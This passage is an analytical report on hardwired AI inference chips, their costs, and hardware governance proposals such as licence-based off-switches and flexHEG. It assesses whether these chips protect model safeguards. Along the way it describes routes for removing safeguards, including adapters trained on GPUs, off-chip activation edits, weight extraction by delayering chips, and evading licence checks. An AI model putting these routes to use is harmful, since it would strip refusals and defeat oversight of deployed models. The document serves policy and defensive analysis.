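The model lost some quality because Taalas rounded its weights to a mix of 3 and 6 bits each. Bajic, who co-founded the company, acknowledges that the model does somewhat worse than the same Llama on a GPU. The next generation, HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format.

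Taalas keeps most of the design secret, but its executives outlined it to the trade publication The Next Platform. According to *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, mask ROM holds the weights, and SRAM beside it holds the cache for the text the model is reading, along with any adapters. One HC1 chip has room for 8 billion weights on 815 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest chip a factory can print in one piece. Taalas expects HC2 to hold up to 20 billion, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips.

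Building a different model into the chip requires changing only two of its more than 100 layers, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). Taalas says it can turn a new set of weights into working hardware in two months.

### A larger model on sixteen chips

The gpt-oss design comes mainly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It is much more ambitious than HC1, with 120 billion weights spread over 16 chips of about 827 square millimetres each. It is not a product, but Liu and colleagues laid out the circuits, checked them against the factory's design rules and simulated the complete system. They estimate its total output at about 250,000 tokens a second, and it could work on up to 216 requests at once.

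Only four of the upper wiring layers differ from one chip to the next, which keeps down the cost of the masks. Those layers don't hold everything the model learned in training, however. Each chip has its own rewritable memory, which holds the cache and the learned table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Anyone able to write to this memory could change the table, although it's unclear how much that alone would change the model's behaviour.

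The published design does not support adapters. Liu and colleagues list LoRA as future work. It would mean leaving a small share of the weights changeable, and they see no obvious technical obstacle to this.

Wiring the weights into the circuit should also prevent the usual kind of training on the chip itself, because the backward pass uses the weights in the opposite direction and the circuit only works one way. A chip that reads its weights from ROM before multiplying is less restrictive, because a designer could support both directions.

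### Designs for phones and other small devices

Guan and colleagues' TOM would hold a model with 2 billion weights. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1, so multiplying by it means subtracting the input, skipping it or adding it. Its ROM is built from ordinary logic that produces the 1s in the stored pattern, and the 0s take up almost no space. In simulation, TOM generated about 3,300 tokens a second on 5.3 watts. It would cover 57 square millimetres, a little over half the area of the main chip in an iPhone 15 Pro.

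*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Keio University in Japan, uses the same three-valued weights and stores two of them in each transistor. Each side of the transistor connects to one of three lines, which stand for −1, 0 and +1. The results come from simulating a finished layout. BitROM is further from fitting in a phone than TOM. A model with a billion weights and its cache would need about 27 square centimetres of silicon, even on a more modern process than the one simulated.

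Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described a predecessor to both designs, *ROMA*. They put the base model in ROM and adapters in SRAM, reasoning that a finished base model is stable while its uses keep changing.

*CHIPSMORE* (2026) splits the model in the same way but keeps the base weights in resistive memory (RRAM). The chip programs this memory once, and it then holds its contents without power. The memory is still physically rewritable, although the chip looks hardwired from the outside. Li gives the memory's lifetime as between a million and a billion writes. The weights therefore stay fixed only as long as the chip's controls don't rewrite them.

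| Design | Model | Where the fixed weights are | Adapters | Stage | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mask ROM | Yes | Working chip | Bajic |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences design | gpt-oss 120B | Upper wiring of 16 chips | Future work | Layout and simulation | Liu and colleagues |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | Llama-2-7B | Arithmetic circuits | No | Simulation and small prototype | Li |
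| ROMA | Llama models of 3 or 8 billion weights | ROM | Yes | Proposed design | Wang and colleagues |
| BitROM | Falcon3-1B | ROM, two weights per transistor | Yes | Layout and simulation | Zhang and colleagues |
| TOM | BitNet-2B | ROM made of logic | Yes | Simulation | Guan and colleagues |

### Adapters work on fixed weights

LoRA doesn't change the base weights, so it suits a chip that can't change them. TOM runs the base model from ROM and the adapter from SRAM, then adds their outputs, which has the same effect as rewriting the ROM.

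The adapter can be trained on any GPU, and in the tampering experiments described earlier, adapters removed safeguards almost as well as full fine-tuning did. Fixed weights are therefore a weak defence on any chip that loads adapters from anyone.

Zhang and colleagues tested adapters that added only 0.2–0.3% to a model's number of weights. One raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on a reading test from 32.5 to 40.8 out of 100. The researchers didn't test the effect on refusals.

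A designer might try to leave room for useful adapters but not harmful ones. Shrinking the memory probably wouldn't work, because removing refusals takes so little data that a very small adapter may be enough. Restricting where adapters attach is a more interesting idea. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters on four of the seven weight matrices in each layer barely improved the reading score, while smaller ones on the other three did almost as well as adapters on all seven. But a maker would have to find places where adapters help with ordinary tasks and leave refusals alone. A reading test can't show whether such places exist, and I expect they would be hard to find, because even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

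Who can load an adapter depends on who runs the chip. Taalas hosts HC1 itself, so it can decide which adapters its customers use. A company that bought the cards for its own servers would probably choose its own adapters.

Every model in the table is open-weight, and hardwiring an open-weight model doesn't protect its safeguards, because people can still download the weights and alter them on a GPU. The public weights also make it easier to train an adapter for the chip. HC1's rounded Llama differs slightly from Meta's original, so an adapter trained on the original might work less well on the chip, but would probably keep much of its effect.

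Hardwiring could make a private model harder to fine-tune. The Next Platform speculates that OpenAI or Anthropic might order chips with their own models built in. If the chip's owner couldn't read the weights, they would have trouble training an adapter elsewhere. But if the chip accepted any adapter, the owner could still try forward-only training, which needs no access to the weights. Training this way is slow, though a chip as fast as HC1 would partly make up for that.

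### A chip with no adapter path

Two of the published designs, Li's and the Chinese Academy of Sciences', have no adapter path, but neither omits it to protect safeguards. Li wanted efficiency and protection against copying, and considers the lack of updates the design's main limitation because it prevents personalising the model. As a compromise, Li suggests a hybrid chip that would keep 30–40% of the weights in rewritable memory. In a 7-billion-weight model, more than 2 billion weights could then be changed, about a hundred times as many as a typical small adapter contains.

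If the model is private, a chip with no adapter path and no rewritable weights would prevent the chip's owner from fine-tuning the model, loading an adapter or editing the weights directly.

An owner could still change how the model behaves if part of the calculation happens outside the chip. In Li's design, the chip does only the multiplications by fixed weights. The owner's computer handles attention and picks each token of the answer, and data passes between the two at each of the model's 32 layers. An owner who controls that computer could change the numbers as they pass through it, which amounts to adding an adapter outside the chip. To prevent this, the chip would have to do the whole calculation and exchange only text with the outside. The Chinese Academy of Sciences design comes closer, because its chips handle attention and choose the tokens themselves.

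The owner might also extract the weights and run them elsewhere. Li estimates that hardwiring raises the cost of extraction from about $2,000 to over $50,000, because an attacker has to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope. The second figure looks low by Li's own numbers, since renting the equipment costs $5,000–10,000 a day and Li expects the work to take three to six months. At that rate, $50,000 buys at most ten days. But Li also warns that fixed weights leave repeatable traces in a chip's power use, which might give a skilled attacker a cheaper way to extract them.

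### Adapters signed by the maker

A maker could instead keep the adapter memory and control what goes into it by signing each approved adapter with a private key. The chip would have the matching public key in its fixed circuitry and reject any adapter whose signature failed the check.

Taalas's announcement and the papers on BitROM and TOM explain how adapters run, but don't describe any way to check who made them. *What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes hypothetical GPUs that run only the original published versions of models. The post notes that this would hinder researchers and hobbyists with harmless fine-tunes, and suggests applying the rule only to dangerously powerful models. Requiring signed adapters on a hardwired chip would cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Apple's former rule requiring permission for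 adapters was looser, since it covered only their release in apps.

A signature check would stop an owner from loading an adapter trained on a rented GPU, while letting the maker add features and repair mistakes. It has weaknesses of its own:

- A signature shows who approved an adapter, not that the adapter is safe. A maker that signed its customers' adapters would have to screen them, just as a developer with a fine-tuning service does.
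- If someone stole the private key, they could approve adapters for every chip already sold, and the maker couldn't replace the public key built into those chips.
- An old adapter with a known flaw would still have a valid signature. To reject it, the chip would need some permanent writable memory to record which versions the maker had withdrawn.

If a maker finds that its model helps with some dangerous task, it can issue a signed adapter to stop it. But an owner who wants that help can leave the adapter out and run the original model. This repair only works if the chip is built not to run without the adapter.

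### A flaw that stays

In the blog post *AI baked into silicon*, Falk finds that hardwired chips have both advantages and drawbacks for safety compared with open-weight models. A hardwired model is harder to alter than a downloaded one. Each copy is also a physical object, so anyone who wants to misuse the model has to obtain a chip, whereas downloaded weights can be copied millions of times.

But as with a downloaded model, once somebody else has the chip, its maker can't see what people use it for, cut off their access or correct the model. Any dangerous ability or weakness in the model's refusals remains for as long as the chip works.

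Falk recognises that HC1's adapter memory weakens the first advantage, and expects that any method of using it to remove safeguards would spread. Falk describes this as hacking, which would take an attacker with resources. That may be true of a locked consumer device, but loading an adapter is normal use on a server card whose maker advertises adapter support.

The second advantage is real but limited. Although people can't copy the chip, they can copy an adapter file, which would work on every chip with the same model. One altered chip could also serve many people over the internet. Falk estimates that a fast reader reads about five tokens a second, and at that rate HC1 could produce enough text for about 3,400 people at once.

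The drawbacks depend on where the chip is. Taalas aims HC1 at data centres, according to heise online. Whatever chip the model runs on, a data centre operator can log requests, filter answers, close accounts and unplug the chip. The maker can do none of this after selling the chip inside a device that works offline, the kind of product Falk expects hardwired models to suit best.

A flaw in the built-in model could last until the chip is replaced. Guan and colleagues expect makers to release new hardware with an updated base model about once a year, and Li has in mind products that keep the same model for one or two years. Taalas's two-month turnaround would let a maker sell corrected chips sooner, but wouldn't fix those already in use. Guan and colleagues partly address this by using TOM's adapter memory to correct errors in the base model as well as to add skills. A chip without that memory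 is safer from tampering but can't receive such corrections.

Falk argues that makers therefore need to test a model thoroughly before they build it into millions of chips, though today's tests are far from comprehensive. They also need to test the version that goes on the chip. HC1's Llama is a copy of Meta's with rounded weights, and the rounding changes the weights that store the refusals, so safety results for the original may not hold for the chip.

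## What specialised chips cost and who would buy them

Before a factory can make a new chip, someone has to pay engineers to design it, license software tools and ready-made circuits, and buy the photomasks that print each layer. These one-off costs are called non-recurring engineering (NRE) costs. If they total F dollars and each of N chips costs c dollars to make, the average cost per chip is F/N + c.

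A GPU runs any model, so Nvidia can spread the cost of one design over every customer it has. The maker of a hardwired chip can spread its design cost only over customers who want one particular model, and has to pay part of F again whenever the weights change. Hardwired chips will therefore become common only where many people want the same weights for a long time.

### The bill for a 120-billion-weight model

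The most detailed public estimate comes from Liu and colleagues, who designed hardware with gpt-oss 120B's weights built into the wiring. They first considered the direct approach of giving each weight its own small circuit, which would need about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, split across more than 200 chips. Each chip would hold different weights, so each would need its own set of masks, at about $30 million a set. The masks alone would cost over $6 billion.

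Moving the weights into the upper wiring shrinks the design to 16 chips. These chips differ only in that wiring, so they can share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones. Sharing cuts the cost of the masks to about $65 million, from the $480 million that 16 full sets would cost. Wafers, testing, packaging, licensed circuits, tools and services add $119 million, for a total of $184 million.

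Changing the weights later would cost $44.3 million, including $36.9 million for new masks. This price applies only if the new model has the same number and size of layers as the old one. Liu and colleagues leave changes to the layers' number or size to future work, so a new generation of model might cost far more to wire in.

### Spreading the cost

An operator that runs these 16-chip systems for three years with the same weights pays $184 million in one-off costs. Replacing the weights every year means two changes and raises the total to $272.6 million. Replacing them every six months means five changes and raises it to $405.5 million. The table divides these totals by the number of systems in service and by three years.

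| Systems in service | Same weights for three years | New weights every year | New weights every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $61.3 million | $90.9 million | $135.2 million |
| 10 | $6.1 million | $9.1 million | $13.5 million |
| 100 | $613,000 | $909,000 | $1.35 million |
| 1,000 | $61,000 | $91,000 | $135,000 |

Going from one system to ten saves far more than keeping the weights six times as long. But the table leaves out the cost of manufacturing additional systems, and an operator with 1,000 systems would have to replace all of them whenever the weights change. At high volumes, short model lifetimes therefore raise costs by more than the table shows.

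Few operators could use 1,000 systems anyway, because a single system running at about 250,000 tokens a second would produce nearly 8 trillion tokens a year.

### The comparison with GPUs

Liu and colleagues calculate that their design would give 12.65 times as much output per dollar as a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs over three years, or 8.57 times as much if the weights were changed every year. They put the cluster's total cost at $530 million, including $45 million for electricity.

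These ratios look too favourable to hardwired chips, partly because they count the output of eight hardwired systems. The paper says elsewhere that its costs assume only one. If $184 million pays for one system, the advantage shrinks to about 1.6 times with weights that stay fixed and almost disappears with weights that change every year.

The other, more important reason is that the paper puts each H100's output at only 45 tokens a second. But gpt-oss 120B uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token, which is roughly 2.5 GB at 4 bits each, and an H100 can read that much from memory over a thousand times a second. GPUs also usually serve many users at once, which raises their output further.

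If an H100 can produce 1,000 tokens a second, one hardwired system would replace 250 GPUs instead of about 5,600. At the paper's prices, those 250 GPUs cost about $13 million over three years. The operator would need at least 14 hardwired systems to recover the one-off cost if the weights never changed, 21 if they changed every year and 31 if they changed every six months. Fourteen systems running at full speed produce about 300 billion tokens a day, and few companies need that many from a single model.

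So the design could still pay for itself, but mainly for the largest AI services. For anyone smaller, renting GPUs would probably be cheaper.

### What Taalas says it spent

A small model costs much less to hardwire. Liu and colleagues estimate the initial cost of using their method for four other models:

| Model | Weights | Estimated one-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | $38 million |
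| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million |

The first row can be compared with a real product. Bajic says that Taalas, with a team of 24, spent $30 million before releasing its chip with Llama 3.1 8B. The two figures don't cover the same things, since Taalas used a different factory process and its $30 million also paid for developing a reusable method. Still, they suggest that tens of millions of dollars is about right for a first small model.

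Later models should cost Taalas less, because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change. In Liu and colleagues' design, four layers of wiring take ten masks, and each mask costs about $230,000. If Taalas's two layers took five masks at the same price, the masks for a new 8-billion-weight model would cost a little over $1 million. Those for a trillion-weight model spread over 50 of the company's second-generation chips would cost nearly $60 million. These are rough guesses, because Taalas hasn't published its mask costs.

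Taalas's claim of two months from model to chip is also unclear. Bajic says the company can turn a new model into hardware in that time, but SiliconANGLE describes it as the time to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. If SiliconANGLE is right, customers would also have to wait for manufacturing.

### The market in late 2026

AMD, which competes with Nvidia in GPUs, thought Taalas's method was worth much more than it had cost to develop. Taalas had raised $219 million from investors. AMD agreed to buy the company on 6 August 2026 and completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*).

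Nvidia reportedly paid far more, about $20 billion, to license Groq's technology. The two deals differ too much for their prices to measure demand, but the larger one was for a design that can run any model that fits in its memory.

No chip with a frontier model built in appears to have reached customers yet. In February, Bajic promised a mid-sized reasoning model on the first-generation chip by spring and a frontier model on the second generation, HC2, in winter. In August, Taalas was still preparing a product for large models, 권 (2026) reported in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*. In November, 박 reported that AMD will add the technology to its plans for future AI chips, but mentioned no finished frontier product. The winter target hasn't passed, though a change of owner could easily delay the chip.

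*AMD buys Taalas to advance AI inference* (Davison, 2026) reports that AMD called inference one of the fastest-growing parts of the AI market in its announcement. AMD sells inference chips, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, which is about growth and not about inference's share of AI computing. That share is harder to establish, partly because operators may count the inference done during reinforcement learning as training.

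Inference chips could spread quickly even if no safety rule required them, because customers already want faster and cheaper answers. Bajic claims that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems and uses a tenth of the power. Even if the real savings are half as large, many companies will be interested.

The new chips are joining GPUs in data centres, not replacing them. AMD intends to put Taalas's chips in the same racks as its Instinct GPUs, and Nvidia sells Groq 3 racks to work beside its Rubin GPUs. 권 reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that no single chip suits every job, but that she expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run new models as they appear. An operator that buys a mixed system can still fine-tune models on the GPUs.

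### Do models change too quickly?

Su's point about new models is the main commercial argument against hardwiring frontier models. Leading developers replace their best models every few months, and customers who pay for the best model tend to switch to its replacement. Taalas launched a chip with Llama 3.1 about a year and a half after Meta released the model, and Bajic conceded that the model was "clearly not on the leading edge".

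A two-month wait for hardware would use up a third of a six-month commercial life. A developer could avoid the wait by sending the weights to the factory before release, but it would then have to freeze them before the last safety tests. It could fix any problems found in those tests only by using an adapter or paying another $44.3 million to change the weights.

General-purpose chips also keep getting cheaper to use. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* reports Nvidia's claim that its Blackwell GPUs have cut the cost of inference with open models tenfold. Nvidia has an interest in that figure, but even a smaller fall would be a problem for a buyer who had just paid to fix a model in silicon for three years, because the hardwired chip would still have to compete with the GPUs available in its third year.

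Liu and colleagues think the need for flexibility is overstated, because large companies usually run only one or a few models of their own. They assume a production model lasts three years, with new weights each year, and give GPT-4 as an example. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can also spread the cost across them. A leading developer could afford the estimated $462 million for a trillion-weight model, which would buy about 15,400 H100 GPUs at the paper's price of $30,000 each.

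Cost alone probably wouldn't stop a frontier developer from hardwiring a model into chips. The bigger risk is that customers will want a different model by the time the chips arrive. Revising the chips each year reduces that risk only if each new model keeps the old architecture, and developers often change the architecture to improve the model.

The argument for hardwiring is stronger when the job stays the same. A company that uses a model to sort customer emails or turn speech into notes doesn't need each new release once the model does the job well. According to HotHardware, the healthcare AI company Sully.ai uses gpt-oss 120B, which can't match the latest proprietary models but may be "good enough". A customer like that could keep the same weights for years.

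Hardwired chips seem likely to sell best for models where they would do little for safety. The models that suit hardwiring best are stable, fairly small and usually open-weight. Such models have less dangerous abilities than new frontier models, and anyone can download the open-weight ones and fine-tune them on other hardware. Safeguards matter most on private frontier models, which suit hardwiring less well because developers replace them soonest.

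### Who would pay for a chip that can't be adapted?

A hardwired chip that accepts no adapters would resist safeguard removal much better than the HC1. It would also be harder to sell, because many companies want to adapt a model to their own terminology or procedures. Bajic presents adapter support as one way the HC1 "retains flexibility".

Leaving adapters out would save so little that no maker would give up customers to do it. Rewritable memory needs about six times as many transistors per bit as ROM, but an adapter stored there with 0.3% as many weights as the model would still add only about 2% to the transistors that store the weights, at equal precision.

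Adapters also let a developer repair mistakes cheaply. Without them, the developer would have to pay for new masks, manufacture new chips and persuade owners to replace the old ones.

Some buyers might accept a model that never changes. A toy or household appliance may need only a small model for a narrow task. The maker of a medical device might even prefer a model that nobody can alter after regulators have tested it. But most of these sales would be of weak models that pose little risk even without their safeguards.

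The more important customer is a developer that wants to sell a powerful private model inside other people's machines. It has commercial reasons to stop buyers from copying the weights, and a scandal over a version with its safeguards removed could hurt its reputation. Yet a chip that loaded only the developer's signed adapters would address most of these concerns and let the developer sell upgrades. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has even less reason to buy a chip that can't load adapters, since it already decides which ones to load.

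Buyers have little reason to pay more for tamper resistance, because most of the harm from a model stripped of its safeguards would fall on other people. A bank, for example, gains nothing from a chip that stops it from removing safeguards. If buyers care only about speed and price, manufacturers will probably make inference chips that accept adapters. Demand for tamper resistance could grow if the law made developers or owners liable for altered models, or if governments refused to buy chips that accept unsigned adapters.

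### The chips already sold

Any limit on new chips would also leave in place the GPUs that people already own, which remain useful for years. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and five years later Amazon was still renting it out for about $5 an hour per GPU. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives cloud prices of $2.82 to $5.64 an hour for computing power comparable to an A800, the version of the A100 that Nvidia sold in China. It puts the cost for a company that owns the card at about $0.79 an hour.

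At those rental prices, the ten-million-token fine-tune of an 8-billion-weight model would cost about $3 to $6. Two A100s could complete more than 40 such jobs a day. So it makes little difference whether the world has one million unrestricted GPUs or ten million, because a tiny fraction of either would be enough for this kind of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes more hardware, but still a very small part of the existing stock. Renting the 70 GPUs needed to hold 2.8 trillion weights would cost roughly $200 to $400 an hour, and training an adapter would take a few more GPUs. Finding people with the expertise to make the GPUs work together may be harder than finding the money.

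A limit on new chips could affect large training runs much sooner than small fine-tuning jobs. Large runs occupy thousands of GPUs for months, so a developer would notice if old GPUs broke down and it could buy only restricted replacements. Someone who wants to fine-tune a small model needs just one or two old GPUs that still work.

Specialised chips might even make fine-tuning cheaper for a while. If operators move their inference to faster hardware, they may rent out or sell their old GPUs, which other people could use for fine-tuning.

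## Chips that enforce rules on how they are used

Buyers have little reason to pay for chips that limit what buyers can do with them, so restricted chips would probably spread only if governments required them. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several designs that a government could require. Most would add a mechanism to an ordinary AI chip, which could still train and run models as long as its user followed certain rules.

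Kulp and colleagues at RAND published two of these proposals in January 2024, as part of a search for security features that might exempt a chip from US export controls. The same month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers. The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in which a separate security processor supervises each AI chip. The idea is Dalrymple's, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues develop it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

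The last column of the table gives Ansari's rating of how ready each mechanism is. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without new research, "requires research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has shown a clear way to build it.

| Proposal | What the chip checks | Who sets the rule | What happens on a breach | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
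| Offline licensing (RAND) | Whether its licence is current | Whoever signs the licences, such as an export regulator | The chip slows to 1% of its normal speed | Requires research |
| Fixed sets (RAND) | Which other chips it is linked to | Whoever approves the set | Links outside the set stay slow | Speculative |
| Operating licences (CNAS) | Whether its signed certificate is current | A regulator | The chip slows down or stops | Near-term with today's security features, requires research against strong attackers |
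| Embedded off-switches (Petrie) | How much of its usage allowance is left | Whoever signs the licences | Parts of the chip stop working | Requires research |
| flexHEG rules | Details of the work itself | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments | The chip refuses the work | Requires research |
| flexHEG list of approved work | Whether an authority has signed this model and its safeguards | The authorities that sign | The chip refuses the work unless its owner has a licence | Requires research, as part of flexHEG |

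### Licences that run out

Petrie and colleagues note that a regulator can reliably disable a chip only if the chip needs regular licences to keep running, so that the regulator can withhold the next one. Sending a command to switch the chip off isn't reliable, because the owner controls the chip's connections and can block the command.

James Petrie has designed a detailed version, which Ansari summarises. The chip generates a random number, and the issuer signs a licence for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its read-only memory and then tops up a usage allowance. The chip uses up this allowance as it works and fails when none is left. Petrie would repeat this circuit thousands of times across the chip, with each copy controlling an essential function, so that an attacker couldn't remove the check by disabling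 one circuit. Ten thousand copies of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

In RAND's gentler version, a chip whose licence has expired keeps running, but at 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests that such a scheme could work commercially.

None of these licences depends on what the chip is computing, so a licensed owner can fine-tune a model at full speed. RAND's penalty wouldn't stop an unlicensed owner either. It amounts to the same hundredfold slowdown that MIRI gave as an example, and the 64-example fine-tune would still finish in under seven hours. A chip that stopped completely would prevent fine-tuning, but a regulator would first need a reason to refuse the licence, and it would have little chance of noticing a job that normally takes under four minutes.

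Fixed sets allow fast links only within an approved group of chips. CNAS discusses a comparable limit of 1 GB a second outside the group, an idea the US Commerce Department had raised. Like the network limits that MIRI considered, fixed sets don't affect a fine-tuning run that fits inside one group.

### What flexHEG would add

A flexHEG chip would sit inside a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. Everything going in or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could check the AI chip's work directly. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses in it.

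The guarantee processor could be set up just to produce evidence. It would keep signed records of which data went into each calculation and combine them into a short statement, for instance that a model's training took fewer than a certain number of operations. Other people could trust this statement without seeing the model. Alternatively, it could block work that broke the rules. To keep the rules current, it could require a software update every three months or so and stop the chip if the owner didn't install it.

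Petrie and colleagues describe a use of flexHEG called controlled deployment. A developer's chips would encrypt a model's weights before sending them out, so that only particular flexHEG chips could decrypt them. Those chips would run the model only with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues expect that a developer could then supply a model to another country, which would be unable to change it, pass it on or remove the safeguards.

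Confidential computing already offers a version of this with weaker physical protection. flexHEG could also make it compulsory, for example through a rule that no model trained with more than a certain amount of computation may ever leave flexHEG chips. Such a rule would protect the model's safeguards well if the enclosures held, but in practice it would also ban developers from releasing the weights of their strongest models.

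### Running only approved models

Controlled deployment limits where a model can run, but it doesn't stop the same chips from fine-tuning another model, such as an open-weight one that the chips' owner has downloaded. To prevent that, the chips would have to limit which models they run.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a chip could accept only trusted computations, such as running particular models with particular protections against misuse switched on. Petrie and colleagues describe how authorities might sign specific jobs as safe, for example inference on one model with one set of safeguards. A chip without an operating licence could run only those jobs. If the authorities signed inference jobs for most popular models, most inference chips could run without a licence, and people would apply for one only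 if they wanted to develop models.

This would turn an ordinary GPU into an inference-only chip by rule, and it would be stricter than nearly all the hardware described so far. An altered model wouldn't match its signature, whether somebody had fine-tuned it, edited its weights directly or merged an adapter into it. A separate adapter would fail too, as long as the signature covered everything the chip loads, even if somebody had trained it on a rented GPU and copied it over. Taalas's HC1, by comparison, has its weights fixed in silicon but still accepts adapters.

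Checking a model and program against an approved list is also much easier than telling fine-tuning apart from inference. The chip can compute a short code from the model and program it has been asked to load, then look for a matching signature.

But the list would also block harmless changes. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records would need either a development licence or a signature for the result, and whoever signed would have to judge whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. A few authorities could perhaps check the most popular models, but they would struggle to check every company's private version. If a regulator handed out development licences freely to avoid that work, those companies could fine-tune without checks.

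Petrie and colleagues also want some approvals to be irrevocable, so that no authority can later deprive people of basic computing. They acknowledge that this is risky, because people may discover ways to misuse a model long after its release. An approved model would also still answer any harmful requests that its safeguards fail to block.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a second fallback, which would let unlicensed chips run anything as long as the group of chips is small enough. They reason that people with bad intentions can always find a little unrestricted computing, so restricting small jobs is "practically always largely futile". That reasoning fits fine-tuning today, and it means flexHEG might not restrict fine-tuning at all. If regulators chose the list of approved models as the fallback, an unlicensed chip couldn't fine-tune anything, but if they chose the small-group exemption,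 it could fine-tune most models.

### The exemption for gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie say that Nvidia's best gaming GPUs aren't dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre GPUs and may be better value. They still think governments could probably exempt gaming GPUs, provided nobody could stockpile them for large clusters. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a company that bought them by the thousand.

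They accept that consumer GPUs would still give malicious people modest amounts of computing, "which could be used for e.g. fine tuning and inference". But they argue that these people would be unlikely to have the weights of any powerful model, because flexHEG chips would be guarding the weights.

So the flexHEG proposal protects the safeguards mainly by keeping the weights secret, as with other private models. The exemption does little harm if a model never leaves the protected chips, but it removes most of the benefit for an open-weight model. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory has room to train a small adapter for an 8-billion-weight model. Tightening the rules later would be hard; Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could recall the cards already in people's homes.

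They suggest a small tax on more general chips as a cheap way to reduce the problem over time. Games consoles contain capable chips but make it difficult to run arbitrary software, and the tax could encourage manufacturers to lock down more consumer products in the same way. Most buyers might not notice the restrictions. People who want to fine-tune models would notice, but they could pay the tax or buy a second-hand card.

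### Security designed for large training runs

Most of these proposals aim to control the training of frontier models. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for concentrating on developers that train with more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, and leaving start-ups and academics alone. That is sensible for their purpose, because there are few such developers and they can't easily hide.

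Fine-tuning takes far fewer chips than the original training, and far more people do it. Ansari cites an estimate that it typically uses less than 1% as much computation, and the small fine-tunes that remove refusals use much less than that. The same source calls fine-tuning "very widespread and thus impractical for regulators to track".

The difference in scale also affects how secure the chips have to be. Ansari argues that they needn't be impossible to break. A government with a good laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive, and inspectors could find traces of the tampering. Nuclear inspections rest on the same idea. The argument is persuasive for a large training run, which needs thousands of working chips for months, but much less so for safeguard removal, where one altered chip may be enough and evidence of tampering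 doesn't help once the stripped model is on the internet.

Aarne and Petrie make the same distinction in their list of threats. They write that an attacker would have to break many chips to secretly train a frontier model, but only a few to violate rules on fine-tuning, and perhaps only one to extract a powerful model.

The proposed plan for checking factories would have inspectors thoroughly examine a random one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 compromised devices had been slipped into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With ten compromised devices, the chance falls to about 1%. The plan also includes cameras in the factory and random allocation of chips to customers, so an attacker couldn't count on receiving the compromised ones. But random sampling by itself would rarely catch an attack limited to the few chips needed for fine-tuning.

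### How long it would take

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically possible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Others are more doubtful. Ansari quotes an earlier survey of computing governance that called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

Parts of the technology already exist. An H100 has the built-in keys that confidential computing relies on, checks the signature on its low-level software when it starts, and counts operations for performance testing. But according to the RAND report, Nvidia designed its security features to protect cloud customers from one another, not to withstand a physical attack by the chip's owner, whom a rule on use has to restrain.

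Petrie's tiny off-switches may also need more room than he allows. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit once designers add circuits to stop attackers from learning the key by measuring the chip's power use. O'Gara and colleagues list further open problems, including privacy and the variety of chips and networks a mechanism would have to work with.

Even a finished design would take years to reach wide use. A CNAS report estimated 18 months to four years for development and another four for wide deployment, a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with flexHEG built in would take a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones from frontier development. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this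 decade. flexHEG had no working prototype when Ansari rated it in April 2026, so the full design no longer looks achievable by that date.

In these estimates, a GPU counts as displaced when developers stop using it for frontier models. Older GPUs can still fine-tune models, so a restriction on fine-tuning would take much longer to have any effect.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two quicker routes. One is to fit the guarantee processor to existing servers, perhaps in place of the part that connects each chip to the network. The other is to change the chips' low-level software so that they need regular authorisation. Both would cover some chips that companies already own. However, an attacker can disconnect added parts more easily than built-in ones, and the software option relies on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

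Delay could make a common chip design harder to impose. A few governments could impose one now because only a handful of companies can manufacture the most advanced chips. If China or others catch up, they could make chips without the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues note that even under an international agreement, a country with its own factories could leave gradually by producing unrestricted chips again.

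### What US law requires

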